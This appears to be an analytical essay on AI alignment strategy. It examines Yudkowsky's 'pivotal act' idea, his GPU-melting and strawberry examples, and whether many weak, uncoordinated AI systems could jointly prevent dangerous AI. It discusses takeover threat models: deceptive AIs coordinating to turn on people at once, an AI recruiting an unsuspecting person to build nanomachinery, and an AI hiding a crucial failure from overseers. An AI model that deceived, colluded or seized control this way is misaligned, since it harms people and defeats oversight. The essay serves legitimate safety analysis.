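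Ngo thought that dangerous abilities might come in degrees. He described an AI that does excellent experimental work for a few hours or days but loses track of its aims after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to pursue longer plans. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting a system's attention span was a sensible precaution, but he did not think all such precautions together would make a pivotal act safe. He also thought the limits might fail, recalling that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000.

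Shah's case for optimism depends on how the intelligence an AI needs to defeat its operators' precautions compares with the intelligence it needs to carry out a pivotal act. Precautions raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly. If an AI only writes plans for people to carry out, for example, a lethal plan has to be complicated enough that they don't notice where it leads. Shah thought there was a fair chance that such measures would hold until AI was intelligent enough for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky compared looking for systems that are weak enough to be safe but can still do world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water".

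He also suspected that the vagueness of "AI that helps with alignment" was hiding the difficulty. The phrase might mean a brilliant system that hands over a complete solution, which would be deadly, or a research assistant that summarizes papers, which would be safe but too weak. It might also mean using new training methods to translate a neural network's internal workings into ordinary language, which he already expected people to try but did not expect to be enough. Shah said that he meant the last of these, and that the ambiguity was not the source of their disagreement.

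The history of AI gives some support to Ngo and Shah. Ngo observes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI has met several of its "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Yudkowsky may likewise be overestimating how general an AI must be to carry out a pivotal act. But a pivotal act, unlike a chess move, must work against people who are not bound by the rules of a game and can change their plans, move their equipment or start again in secret.

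### Melting GPUs and copying strawberries

To show how much power he had in mind, Yudkowsky described a swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world. GPUs are the graphics chips that run most advanced AI. He has repeatedly said he does not propose to do this. He calls the example a "mild overestimate" of the necessary power, and says he has another act in mind that would be easier to align. He has not named it because he believes every sufficiently powerful act is politically unacceptable. By using the GPU example, he can discuss that problem and tell anyone who is outraged that he doesn't plan to do it.

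Aligning an AI to destroy the world's GPUs would be needlessly hard because the machines would have to find every GPU in a complicated world without harming anything else. The AI's developers also could not rehearse the task. AI systems usually learn from huge numbers of attempts, but people would notice after the first few failed attacks. The system would have to learn in safe conditions and then get a far more dangerous job right, so its good behaviour would have to carry over along with its skill. Yudkowsky tests alignment proposals by asking how they would apply to a system that could shut down all the GPUs. He says many clever proposals fail at once because they work only on systems too weak for the job.

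The machines could be numerous and very simple. Designing them is the difficult part, and the example does not show that a single AI would have to do all the design work.

Yudkowsky's strawberry task tests the same abilities on a smaller scale. An AI must make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, put them on a plate, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry this precisely requires biotechnology that nobody has, so an AI that succeeds is very capable. Making strawberries when it could have done something else shows that people can direct it. If it then stops, it has accepted a limit on its actions.

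Some people doubt that the task is a good measure. One commenter argued that even an aligned AI might fail, because it would care about the 1.8 people who die every second and would not want to stand by. Another questioned what "nothing else" means, since making strawberries must affect something besides the strawberries. A defender of the task suggested giving the AI a room full of resources, or a football stadium if necessary, and allowing it no large effect on the world outside.

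Another commenter saw nothing especially mysterious about copying a strawberry, and described the task as a very large number of moderately hard problems, plus the problem of combining their solutions. If that is right, many limited systems might each solve a few of the problems, though somebody would still have to combine the results. The strawberry task would then show how much ability the whole effort needs, but not how much any one participant needs.

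### The least capable system that would be enough

MIRI used "minimal aligned AGI" to mean the least capable system that could end the acute risk period, but some readers took it to mean an AGI that was only minimally aligned. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger explained that developers should do as much safety work as they can and also give the system as few abilities as possible, because each extra ability is another thing to align and another way to fail. He also said that MIRI's 2017 scenario described how somebody might succeed, though some people had taken it for a plan by MIRI to build AGI itself.

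Keeping a system weak cannot replace making it safe. Bensinger wrote that a good plan should still work, or fail harmlessly, if the AI turns out to be much smarter than its developers intended. A reader asked whether developers could safely run a system with a known flaw that would appear only at a larger scale, as long as they kept the system small. According to a reply on the same page, developers who relied heavily on this with their first AGI would be in serious trouble, and an AI that does not look for forbidden solutions at all is preferable to one that looks for them but lacks the computing power to find them.

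Arbital's "Principle of Minimality" is that developers should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if other plans seem less drastic. For example, an AI that persuaded every government to cooperate would destroy no property, but it would need a detailed understanding of human minds. Yudkowsky considers that more dangerous than the knowledge needed to engineer tiny machines.

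MIRI expected the minimal system to come from a project with very tight security, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good. According to the discussion of Bensinger's clarifications, trustworthy leadership included letting technical leaders delete the code or abandon the project without interference from other managers. The developers would also need to know which problems each part of their AI was working on. In 2017, MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

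These requirements are easier for one project to meet than for fifty, which gives MIRI a practical reason to prefer one excellent project. But they don't show that a single AI is the least capable arrangement that would work. If the work can be divided, each of several systems might need less ability than one system that did everything. MIRI wrote of "task-directed AGI systems" in the plural, though it expected a single project to have the lead.

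### From great power to one powerful system

The five steps show, at most, that ending the danger takes more power than people now have, not that one system must have all of it. Yudkowsky's wording varies on this point. He told Ngo that the first "actor or actors" to build AGI must act, then referred to "the AGI" that performs the pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin*, he says developers must align a system that can do "some single very large thing", where "single" describes the task, not the system.

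Whether a demanding task needs one powerful individual depends on whether the contributions of weaker ones add up. Fifty people with buckets can fill a swimming pool in an afternoon, though none of them could do it alone. But if each of them can jump only one metre, the fifty together still can't clear a two-metre bar. Yudkowsky's argument requires one capable system only if a pivotal act is like the jump, in that weaker systems can't achieve it by combining their efforts.

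He thinks that hard problems call for general patterns of reasoning that work across many subjects, so a collection of narrow tools might never discover what one deep thinker could. He also expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AGI and AI that can destroy the world, which would leave weak systems little time to accumulate useful work. These are reasons to expect a single system to do the job first, but they do not prove that many systems could not do it.

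Yudkowsky's case for a single capable system rests mainly on his picture of a local takeoff. A capable system appears early in such a takeoff, so he has little reason to ask whether weaker systems could have carried out a pivotal act together. In a nonlocal takeoff, even if a pivotal act requires great power, it takes a separate argument to show that one system must have that power. Neither the dialogue nor *AGI Ruin* gives such an argument for weak systems. Yudkowsky does argue that several superintelligences could coordinate so closely that they behaved as one agent, but each of those systems would already be very powerful.

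A commenter on the dialogue raised a similar objection, writing that the passage about the first actors makes implicit assumptions about takeoff. According to the commenter, the passage treats having AGI as a yes-or-no matter and rules out a more gradual route to safety, in which partly aligned AIs make future unaligned AIs slightly less likely. The average AI then becomes better aligned, and the next generation improves matters further until most AI is safe. The commenter did not consider this the most likely future and had some sympathy for Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, but was not confident in that view.

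The objection is right that the argument makes an assumption, but that doesn't mean the gradual route would work. Improving the average isn't enough if one unaligned AI can still kill everyone. The improvement would have to reach every dangerous project, or the aligned systems would have to be able to contain any unaligned ones.

### Would intelligence be enough without factories and time?

Another objection is that a pivotal act is limited mainly by factories, materials and time. An AI might know how to build a machine but still have to wait for people to mine the metal, make the parts and test them. Faster thinking would not shorten those stages much.

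In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky replies that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not need existing industry for long. His example is an AI that orders biological materials online and gets an unsuspecting person to combine them, producing a tiny factory that can build more advanced machinery. Those machines would copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. He says detailed studies of the physics show that at least this much is possible. He adds that critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold became quieter after AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts protein shapes.

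AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that people can underestimate what AI will work out, but the objection is about what happens afterward. A predicted protein still has to be turned into a working device, which may take years of failed experiments even if physics permits the device. Yudkowsky's own estimate gives the leading projects only three months to two years, so even a brilliant AI would be too late if it needed five years to build its machines.

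AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that tried to win by killing everyone within a second would probably doom itself as well if it started from a society like today's. An AI that depends on people to run power stations and replace broken chips cannot safely do without them. A pivotal act is easier in this respect because the AI's operators are alive and can supply what it lacks, though they may need a government's resources to do so.

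Physical limits weaken the idea that intelligence alone is enough, and they could mean that many organizations have to take part. But a capable AI is still needed if the work includes a discovery that only a very intelligent system could make.

### Is the problem political?

Preventing dangerous AI means deciding who may build it and making everyone else comply. That looks like a political problem that a technical feat may not solve. If somebody melted the world's GPUs, factories could make new ones, and governments that lost theirs would have good reason to retaliate. The protection would last only if somebody could also keep people from starting again.

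One participant in a forum discussion of MIRI's plans concluded that any real pivotal act would turn the AI team into a world government, which would be very difficult to do safely. Another participant agreed with much of this but saw no easier route. They thought humans were unlikely to coordinate, and cited humanity's failure to control gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Yudkowsky responds similarly to proposals for joint restraint, arguing that even a successful agreement among the most powerful developers would only buy time unless hardware and software stopped improving everywhere.

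Ngo told Yudkowsky that he was quite uncertain how the geopolitics would work, and that he expected people to take AGI much more seriously once weaker systems had produced great wealth and scientific advances. Shah, summarizing the debate, described Ngo as more optimistic than Yudkowsky about people agreeing not to use dangerous systems, though the two discussed this only briefly.

The political objection is strongest against the claim that people cannot stop dangerous projects without AI. Yudkowsky supports that claim partly by saying that no politically acceptable act is strong enough. But what is politically acceptable can change, and he does not show that governments would lack the power if they had the will. States already have police, inspectors and armies, and large AI projects need chips and electricity that are hard to hide. If the major powers agreed to use these powers, they might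 end the danger without a capable AI system. MIRI itself later supported an international halt. Yudkowsky's worry about ever smaller projects would remain, because an agreement that covers today's large data centres could fail once a dangerous AI needs only a few ordinary computers.

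## Can systems that never act in concert perform a pivotal act together?

Weak systems that share no plan can sometimes achieve together what none of them could achieve alone. A large number of them might end the danger from AI this way if each system's work adds to the rest, but not if success depends on a single step that none of them can take.

Nobody seems to have argued this point at length. The nearest thing is a comment under Johannes Mayer's *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*. The commenter expected that if the last stage of the takeoff takes months or longer, people and AI systems of varying ability will take many actions that together reduce the risk to a low level. Mayer replied that AI could keep greatly improving the world until somebody built a misaligned AGI and everyone died. Neither explained how the many actions would combine, or whether the systems would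 share a plan. The analysis below is therefore mostly a reconstruction, and its numerical examples are invented.

### One capable system or a capable set

"Some system can bring about the pivotal outcome" and "some set of systems can bring it about between them" sound alike, but they are different claims. Let C stand for the ability to bring about the outcome, s for a system and G for a set of systems. The two claims are then:

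∃s C(s)

∃G C(G)

If a single system can bring about the outcome, then some set of systems can, because a set may have only one member. The claim that a capable system must exist is the converse, that if some set can bring about the outcome, then some single system can. This claim is false if there could be a world where some set can but no single system can.

Counting the whole of G as one system would make the claim true only by definition. Similarly, we could call all the cars that wear out a road one vehicle, but we would learn nothing about how heavy a car has to be.

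In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished paper on moral philosophy, Parfit (1988) points out that a group can have some properties that all its members lack, but not others. If each person in a group is old, the group can't be young, but "even though each is weak, we together may be strong." Anyone who thinks a pivotal act needs a capable system has to treat the ability to perform one as more like youth than strength, so that a group can't have it if every member lacks it.

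For uncoordinated systems to count as able to perform a pivotal act together, the actions they choose separately also have to be likely to save the world. It isn't enough that some combination of their available actions would do so, because nobody directs them to choose that combination, whereas a capable system would carry out the pivotal act if its operators directed it to. Suppose ten people each control one dial of a lock, and each dial has ten digits. Everyone can turn their own dial to the right digit, so some combination of available actions opens the lock. But if nobody knows the code and each person picks a digit at random, they have a one in ten billion chance of opening it.

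Parfit compares such situations to a landscape in which higher ground means a better outcome. On a cone-shaped mountain, anyone can improve the outcome alone, because every path leads up. In a flat valley, one person's change makes no difference, but several people could reach higher ground by changing together. On a lower peak, anyone who moves alone makes the outcome worse. His example of a lower peak comes from the philosopher Donald Regan. Two people each choose A or B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. Once both have chosen A, neither can improve the outcome alone.

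Uncoordinated systems therefore do well on the cone-shaped mountain and can get stuck anywhere else. Parfit thinks that people often avoid getting stuck without talking to each other, because one option stands out. In his rescue example, two people save nine lives if both go to the first meeting place, ten if both go to the second or both go to the third, and none if they go to different places. He expects both to choose the first, because no other place would save the same number. But people who reason like this are deliberately matching their choices, which is a way of acting in concert, so systems that never act in concert can't rely on it.

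### When contributions add up

Economists study similar problems with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* builds on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 examined how the supply of a public good depends on the way individual contributions combine. Varian uses the example of a city's defensive wall, built by two people whose efforts are x₁ and x₂. If the wall's strength depends on their total effort, the contributions combine as x₁ + x₂. If the enemy will climb over at the lowest point, the wall is only as good as the smaller effort, min(x₁, x₂). If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, protection depends on the larger effort, max(x₁, x₂).

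Weak systems have the best chance when the outcome depends on the sum of their efforts. Suppose that a dangerous AI could spread through any of 100 computer networks, and that each of ten weaker systems can secure ten of them. If somebody divides the networks among the systems, they secure all 100. If each system independently picks ten at random, the chance that all ten systems miss a given network is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so they secure about 65 networks on average. Securing an average of 99 would take 44 systems.

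Forty-four systems that never communicate can do a job here that none of them could do alone, although the lack of a plan makes it harder.

Indirect interaction can remove most of the need for extra systems. If each system can see that a network is already secure and moves on to another, ten systems are enough again, as long as they don't all choose at the same moment. Prices could have the same effect if the owners of unprotected networks offered more for the work.

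But seeing what others have done can also reduce the total effort. In Varian's model, each participant gains if the system works and bears the cost of their own effort, so they stop when more effort would cost them more than they would gain. When efforts simply add up, the participant with the most to gain relative to their cost does all the work. If participants act in turn, the first may do nothing and leave the work to the next, and the system is never more reliable than when they all choose at once. Even if AI systems don't hold back effort themselves, the companies that run them pay for computing power and might cut back when they see a rival doing the work.

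If a single gap is fatal, the average number of secure networks is also the wrong measure, because the benefit depends on the worst-protected network. With 44 systems choosing at random, the chance that they leave no gap is only about 37%, and an AI that searched for an unprotected network would probably find it. The systems' work still adds up, but raising the chance of complete coverage to 99% takes 88 systems.

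### When only the best effort counts

Suppose instead that twenty systems independently attempt a complete pivotal act, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The system that succeeds carries out the whole act by itself, so it was capable, and this case isn't a counterexample to the claim that a capable system must exist. The other nineteen made it more likely that at least one would succeed, but they did no part of the successful attempt.

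A critic might say that a system with a 5% chance of success isn't capable and just got lucky. That is a fair objection to the word "capable", but it doesn't support the claim that weak systems can share the work, because one system still did all of it.

The 64% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. If developers trained all twenty systems on the same data and the systems share a blind spot, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success stays close to 5%. Indirect interaction can help if each failure is public, since later systems can avoid the same mistake. But it can also make the attempts more alike if everyone copies the most promising one.

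If each of the twenty attempts also carried a 5% risk of killing everyone, the chance of at least one fatal attempt would be 64%. A world with many projects that could each try something drastic is therefore not obviously safer than a world with one.

People are also especially tempted to leave the work to others when only the best effort counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) tested this in experiments where participants contributed in turn. Theory predicted the most free riding when only the largest contribution mattered and the least when only the smallest did, and the results strongly confirmed it. These results make the next case more hopeful than it first appears.

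### When the weakest link decides

Suppose 50 developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone. Each looks fairly safe, but the chance that all 50 avoid disaster is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 99%, every developer would have to reduce its own risk from 2% to about 0.02%.

Weak AI systems might be able to perform a pivotal act together without acting in concert. Imagine 50 developers, each with a 2% risk of making a fatal mistake. Each developer uses two limited AI systems to check its work, and each checker independently catches 90% of fatal mistakes. The first check reduces a developer's risk to 0.2%, and the second reduces it to 0.02%. The world's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 36% to 99%, even if the hundred checkers have no shared plan and no information about one another.

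None of the checkers is a capable system. Even a perfect checker, working for one developer, would raise the world's chance only from 36.4% to 37.2%. In Yudkowsky's deck of cards, a card that improves the odds so little is not pivotal, but the hundred checkers together improve the odds greatly. They have achieved what a pivotal act would achieve, in a world where no single system could, so they count on the broad usage of "pivotal act" but not on the narrow one, which requires someone to have stopped a rival.

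This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a capable system must exist. It shows that the claim isn't logically necessary, but not that anything like this will happen. The example leaves out new developers, and the more of them there are, the safer each one has to be. The table gives the chance that every developer avoids disaster.

| Risk for each developer | 50 developers | 500 developers | 5,000 developers |
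|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | less than 0.01% | almost zero |
| 0.2% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.02% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A hundredfold increase in the number of developers almost exactly cancels a hundredfold improvement in each one's safety. If Yudkowsky is right that smaller and smaller projects will be able to destroy the world, checks that work for today's large companies would have to keep improving to hold the risk steady. Varian finds the same general pattern when participants' costs vary. Adding participants makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their combined effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest participant.

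The checkers also have to fail independently. If both overlook the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 99% to 90%. Every developer has to use them, too. If one of the 50 refuses and keeps its 2% risk, the overall chance of avoiding disaster is 97%. If the developer that refuses is reckless and has a 50% chance of causing disaster, the overall chance is slightly below 50%, however careful the other 49 are.

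Indirect interaction has a better effect here than when efforts add up. In Varian's model, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant, so each matches the others up to the level that is worthwhile for them. If they all choose at once, they may settle anywhere between no effort and a fairly high common level. If they can see what others have already done, they settle at the highest level that the least motivated participant will accept. Published safety records could help developers do the same without any agreement.

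Dietz argues in *What We Together Ought to Do* that when a group has a reason to act, each member may have a reason to contribute, but only if the rest are going to contribute too. Similarly, among the 50 developers, adding two checkers to one developer improves the world's chance by less than one percentage point if no other developer has any, but by two points if all the others already have them.

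Matching has limits. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that even the best stable outcome is inefficient when participants know only their own costs. AI developers are usually in that position, since companies don't tell competitors how much their safety work costs them. The highest level that the least motivated participant accepts may also be very low, and would be close to zero for a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary.

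*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) presents an economic model in which the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member, while the attackers need only one good attempt. Only one attacker takes part, and it may not be the one with the most to gain. If the same were true of AI, protecting only against the most obvious threat would be a mistake. The comparison fits malicious users and misaligned systems better than careless developers, who don't want to cause a disaster.

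Many real problems lie between these extremes. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help. Its examples of cooperation between states include building dikes. AI safety would be a weaker-link problem if careful developers could contain a disaster that began at a careless one. It is a strict weakest-link problem only if the first disaster kills everyone.

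### When one step can't be divided

Some tasks include a step that weak systems can't take however many there are, just as adding more people who can each jump only one metre won't get anyone over a two-metre bar. For AI, the step might be a scientific insight that requires a system to understand several difficult subjects at once.

Adding more systems makes it more likely that at least one finds the insight, but only if the added systems have some chance of finding it. If each of a thousand systems has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But a system that found the insight by luck would still have taken the difficult step alone, so this is another case where only the best effort counts.

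Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that there are no weak pivotal acts and calls it correct. Critch still thinks it would be safer to aim for a pivotal outcome through a process with many participants, because a single laboratory planning to act alone would create more dangerous relations with other laboratories and with militaries. The two positions are compatible because Yudkowsky's argument is about what one weak AI could do, and Critch's participants could do more together, using whatever powers they have as institutions.

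It is hard to tell whether a step is indivisible or whether nobody has yet found a way to divide it. Few people can multiply two fifty-digit numbers in their heads, but a room full of children can do it on paper if somebody gives each child a few digits and explains where to write the answers. Without that shared plan, the children would be as unable to do the task as if it were indivisible. Some pivotal acts might likewise be possible for many weak systems that work to a common design but not for systems that never act in concert.

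Published results can partly replace a plan. Each system can start from the latest result and add to it, with nobody in charge. This works only if a partial result is recognizable as progress and somebody has a reason to produce it. If half a machine is useless, a system looking for useful things to do won't build half and leave the rest to others. In Parfit's terms, the systems are then in a flat valley, where one contribution changes nothing until enough others join it.

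Much of the disagreement about weak systems is about whether a pivotal outcome can be reached through steps that are each useful on their own. Better checking, better security and better tests of AI systems are all useful before the outcome is reached. Developing a machine that scans and runs human brains may have few useful intermediate steps. The arguments discussed here do not settle whether every route to safety contains an indivisible step.

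### Which pattern fits preventing dangerous AI?

Preventing every dangerous AI has a weakest link by its nature, since it fails if one project builds a lethal system. But the systems that protect against any one project can combine in other ways. Several of them might add to one another's work, or the best one might be enough. If pⱼ is the protection against project j, the world's protection is roughly

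min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

where each p depends on the total effort, or on the best effort, that goes into that project. Varian also notes that many systems involve a mixture of the three patterns.

How much one system must be able to do depends on where the protection comes from. A guard that could reach every project would raise every p at once, as Yudkowsky imagines a pivotal act doing, and it would be a capable system. If each project has its own protection, no system needs to reach beyond the project it protects, but every project must then have protection, including those whose owners don't want it.

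Whether uncoordinated systems can succeed also depends on timing. Before anyone has built a lethal AI, the work is largely finding mistakes, closing security gaps and testing designs, which many weak systems can share. If a lethal AI is already running, weak defenders have to overpower something stronger than any of them. Their strength would add up only if the AI had to face them all at once. If it could defeat them one at a time, or hide until it was ready, the outcome would again depend on the weakest defender.

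In Varian's model of a contest between one defender and one attacker, success depends on the difference between their efforts. If defence is easy relative to what the defender stands to lose, and attack is hard relative to what the attacker stands to gain, the defender does just enough to deter the attacker. If the reverse is true, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps trying. Many weak systems could perhaps make attack hard enough to deter a cautious AI. But deterrence wouldn't prevent an accident, or stop an AI that expected its operators to shut it down whatever it did.

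### Would the result be an act?

Some people may accept that a hundred checkers could make the world safe but deny that the checkers have performed an act, because "act" suggests someone who intends to do something. Philosophers' arguments about whether groups without a plan can act bear on this objection.

In *The Ontology of Collective Action*, Ludwig begins with the sentence "We built a boat", which has two meanings. It may mean that we each built a separate boat, so for each person there is an event of boat-building that they brought about. Or it may mean that we built one boat together, so there is one event of boat-building that each person helped to bring about. The two meanings differ only in the order of "each person" and "there is an event". Neither requires the group to be an agent in addition to the people in it.

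On Ludwig's view, an event can have many agents without their adding up to one more agent. So if several systems saved the world together, it doesn't follow that "they" are the single system in question. He argues that the same is true of institutions, and that when people talk about what the Supreme Court did, they are talking about what its members did as members. Ludwig (2016) developed the view at book length in *From Individual to Plural Agency* and extended it to shared intentions.

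People can do something together without a shared plan. Ludwig borrows an example from the philosopher Sara Chant, in which an alarm goes off if two switches flip at the same time. Two people who know nothing about the alarm or each other each flip one switch. They have set off the alarm together, though neither meant to and they didn't intend to do anything together. People who pollute are in much the same position, since no single person could do so much damage and hardly anyone intends it.

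This makes joint action very easy to achieve. Ludwig accepts that any random group of people who each do something have done something together, if we are generous about what counts as an event. If two boy scouts in different parts of town each help an old lady across the street, they have together helped two old ladies across, though unintentionally. By this standard, the hundred checkers have acted together, but so have any hundred programs running today, so their having acted together is no evidence that they could save the world.

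A stricter standard would require that the group be responsible for what happened. In 1970, the philosopher Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act as a group. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) discusses a version of her main example, in which strangers in a subway car watch a bully beat somebody up. The bully is stronger than any one of them. Two passengers could stop him if they organized themselves a little, but nobody moves. Held thought the whole collection could be responsible, and that the responsibility would then belong to every member, perhaps in different proportions.

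Schmid objects that one passenger might have done everything possible to find a partner while the others looked away. The passengers would still have failed to act as a group, but that passenger would deserve no blame. He thinks a collection can be responsible as a whole only if its members are aware of the action, or of the failure to act, as theirs. Held also required some awareness. She argued that if you ring a doorbell that somebody has secretly connected to a bomb, you are not responsible for the deaths.

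The hundred checkers would fail this test, since each is aware of at most one developer's work. But whether an act is pivotal doesn't depend on who is responsible for it. Yudkowsky judges an event by how much it improves the odds, and Mayer says that whether a plan is pivotal depends on what it would actually do to the world, so people can misjudge it. If eating bananas prevented a misaligned AGI, it would be pivotal even if the eater were only hungry. The checkers' lack of shared awareness would matter for assigning credit, but it rules out a pivotal act only on Critch's reading, which requires a single entity.

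The subway example is more troubling in practice. A passenger who intervenes alone gets hurt and changes nothing, so the passengers are on one of Parfit's lower peaks. Two of them can succeed, but only if they first agree to try. Systems that never act in concert therefore cannot provide any part of the protection against AI that requires such agreement, such as confronting a powerful developer that will retaliate.

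In a 1984 book, Parfit argued that it is a moral mistake to ignore the effects of what a group does together. Four years later, he wrote that he had been mistaken, because the effects of single acts are enough to explain what each person should do. In one of his cases, wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to them. Each pint gives every man only one more drop. Parfit thinks each person should still contribute, because the drops add up across all the men. If the cart is already full, an extra pint would overflow, so there is no reason to add it.

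He also thinks nobody can say who belongs to the group without asking whose acts had some effect. The same applies to the AI systems that secured the 100 networks. A system that happened to choose only networks that others had already secured did the same work as the rest but contributed nothing. The way to test a claim that a set of weak systems performed a pivotal act is to look at what each one changed, given what the others did. Every checker may turn out to have made a small improvement, even if none of them came close to being a capable system.

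### Mayer's well-informed researchers

The only published example that comes close to an uncoordinated pivotal act is Mayer's imagined article, from which readers learn enough about alignment to avoid building a misaligned AGI by accident. Each researcher works separately, without instructions. Asked whether this would count as a pivotal act without a central authority, Mayer said it would if the article's contents reached everyone who might make that mistake, now and in the future, and nobody wanted to build a misaligned AGI on purpose.

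The execution is as spread out as anyone could wish. The cause is one article, so everything depends on who could write it.

If an ordinary person could write the article, the example doesn't require AI, and we can ask, as Yudkowsky does, why nobody has done it already. People have written many explanations of the danger, and companies still go on building more powerful systems. That is a reason to doubt that clear writing is all that is missing, though it doesn't prove that a better article is impossible.

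If only a superhuman AI could write the article, that AI is a capable system. Its operators could end most of the danger by asking for the article and publishing it. The readers would do all the later work, but only because one system had done something nobody else could. The AI would also have to understand human minds very well, which Yudkowsky considers one of the most dangerous abilities.

The article may also depend on a hidden, indivisible step. Readers can't learn how to align an AGI from an article if nobody knows how. Either somebody has to solve alignment first, or the article has to persuade its readers not to build an AGI until somebody has. Mayer's description fits the first possibility better, since it is about people who understand alignment too well to fail.

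The example comes closer to showing that weak systems are enough if no single article has to convince everyone. Suppose that 10,000 people could each build a lethal AI, and that many modest AI systems produce separate explanations, experiments and warnings. Each of these reaches all 10,000 people but convinces only a random 1% of those who are still unconvinced. After 917 of them, an average of about one person remains unconvinced, though no system wrote anything remarkable or had to know about the others.

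That result depends on everyone being equally open to persuasion. The systems' separate efforts can add up to persuade more of the people who will listen, but if 1% of the 10,000 never will, 100 dangerous people remain however many explanations the systems produce.

In a reply under the essay, Mayer discusses another use of AI that might suit many weak systems better. An AI would list ways alignment can go wrong, ideally with experiments or mathematical arguments demonstrating each, until the evidence was strong enough to make people stop. He argues that mistakes would do little harm. If half the listed problems turned out not to be real, people would still know about the other half, whereas wrongly believing that a system is safe could kill them. He also thinks it is easier to check that a failure is real than that nothing can fail.

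Mayer had one powerful AI in mind, and he lists reasons for caution. An AI that could do this might already be dangerous, and its findings might help people build more powerful systems. A clever AI might also show people a list of problems that looked complete but left out the one that mattered.

Dividing the search among weaker systems would ease some of these worries. Each system could look for failures by itself and publish what it found, and one that found nothing would do no harm. If one system hid or overlooked a problem, another could still find and report it, unless all of them missed it for the same reason. The published list would grow with no one in charge of it. But if the most important failures appear only in systems much more intelligent than the ones searching, the list might never include them.

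A disaster could also change people's minds. Another commenter imagined a misaligned AI that narrowly fails to take over the world and kills many people, after which the major powers ban further development and enforce the ban by force. The commenter stressed that nobody should try to bring this about. One powerful AI would have caused the ban, but nobody would have directed it to protect the world. Mayer put the chance of a lasting ban at probably less than 10%. He thought governments might conclude that others were rushing ahead and that they could do a better job themselves.

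None of this protects against people who understand the danger and build the system anyway. Mayer suggests that if enough researchers understood alignment, they might win effective regulation. Laws and the people who enforce them would then provide the protection, and the researchers' separate decisions would have led to something much more like a shared plan.

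## Would many AI systems remain uncoordinated?

The example of a hundred AI checkers protecting fifty developers assumed that the checkers had no shared plan. Real systems might have the same owner, come from the same training run or find that they gain by working together. Any of these could make many separate systems act almost like a single system.

### Common owners and common origins

The simplest way to coordinate copies of a model is for one company to own and direct them all. But copies can have different operators. If a company rents its model to ten thousand customers, one copy may be negotiating a lease for a landlord while another negotiates for the tenant. The two copies have the same abilities and habits, but nobody has given them a common task.

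Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, expects this kind of similarity to be widespread. He calls a takeoff homogeneous if the AI systems in use are much alike, especially in how well aligned they are. He argues that training an advanced system will cost far more than running it, so most organizations will license or adapt an existing one. A government that insists on its own system will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced systems to help build later ones, which will tend to resemble them. Less careful groups will eventually be able to match the first advanced system, but Hubinger expects the best systems to be so far ahead by then that the latecomers probably won't threaten humanity's survival.

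A homogeneous takeoff could be local or nonlocal. In a nonlocal one, fifty equally strong companies might all run close relatives of one model. Hubinger thinks such systems could cooperate very easily. If they were deceptive, they might all wait for the best moment and then turn on people together.

One critic answered that humans are also built much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can conflict if each pursues something for itself or its own user, such as copies serving a landlord and a tenant. The critic also expected companies to use similar algorithms but adapt their systems with very different data, which could change how well aligned each one is. Hubinger replied that adapting a general system mostly specifies its task without changing its ultimate goals. He accepted that systems serving different people would have different preferences. Neither side settled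 the empirical question of how much later training changes a system's goals.

Similarity between the systems matters even if they never cooperate. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the survivor is friendly. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them should be friendly, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is safer with some powerful advocates than with a 10% chance of a single friendly survivor. But their argument requires the AGIs' values to vary independently. With twenty independent AGIs, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, but it is still 10% if all twenty inherited their values from the same ancestor.

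### Bargains and matched choices

Systems with different aims may still gain from a deal if the alternative is a war that might destroy them both. Suppose one AI simply wants paperclips and its rival wants staples. Each would much prefer tossing a coin for the universe to both being destroyed, since half a chance of a universe full of what it wants is better than none. Some people doubt that AIs with long-term goals can gain from a deal, because any galaxy that one AI uses is a galaxy its rival can't use. But their conflict would be purely competitive only if one side's gain were always the other's loss, and destruction is a loss for both. A deal may not last, however. If one side later becomes strong enough to take everything, it has little reason to keep its word unless something enforces the deal.

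Weaker systems can bargain in more ordinary ways. For example, two companies' purchasing agents can agree on a price, and either company can sue if the other breaks the contract.

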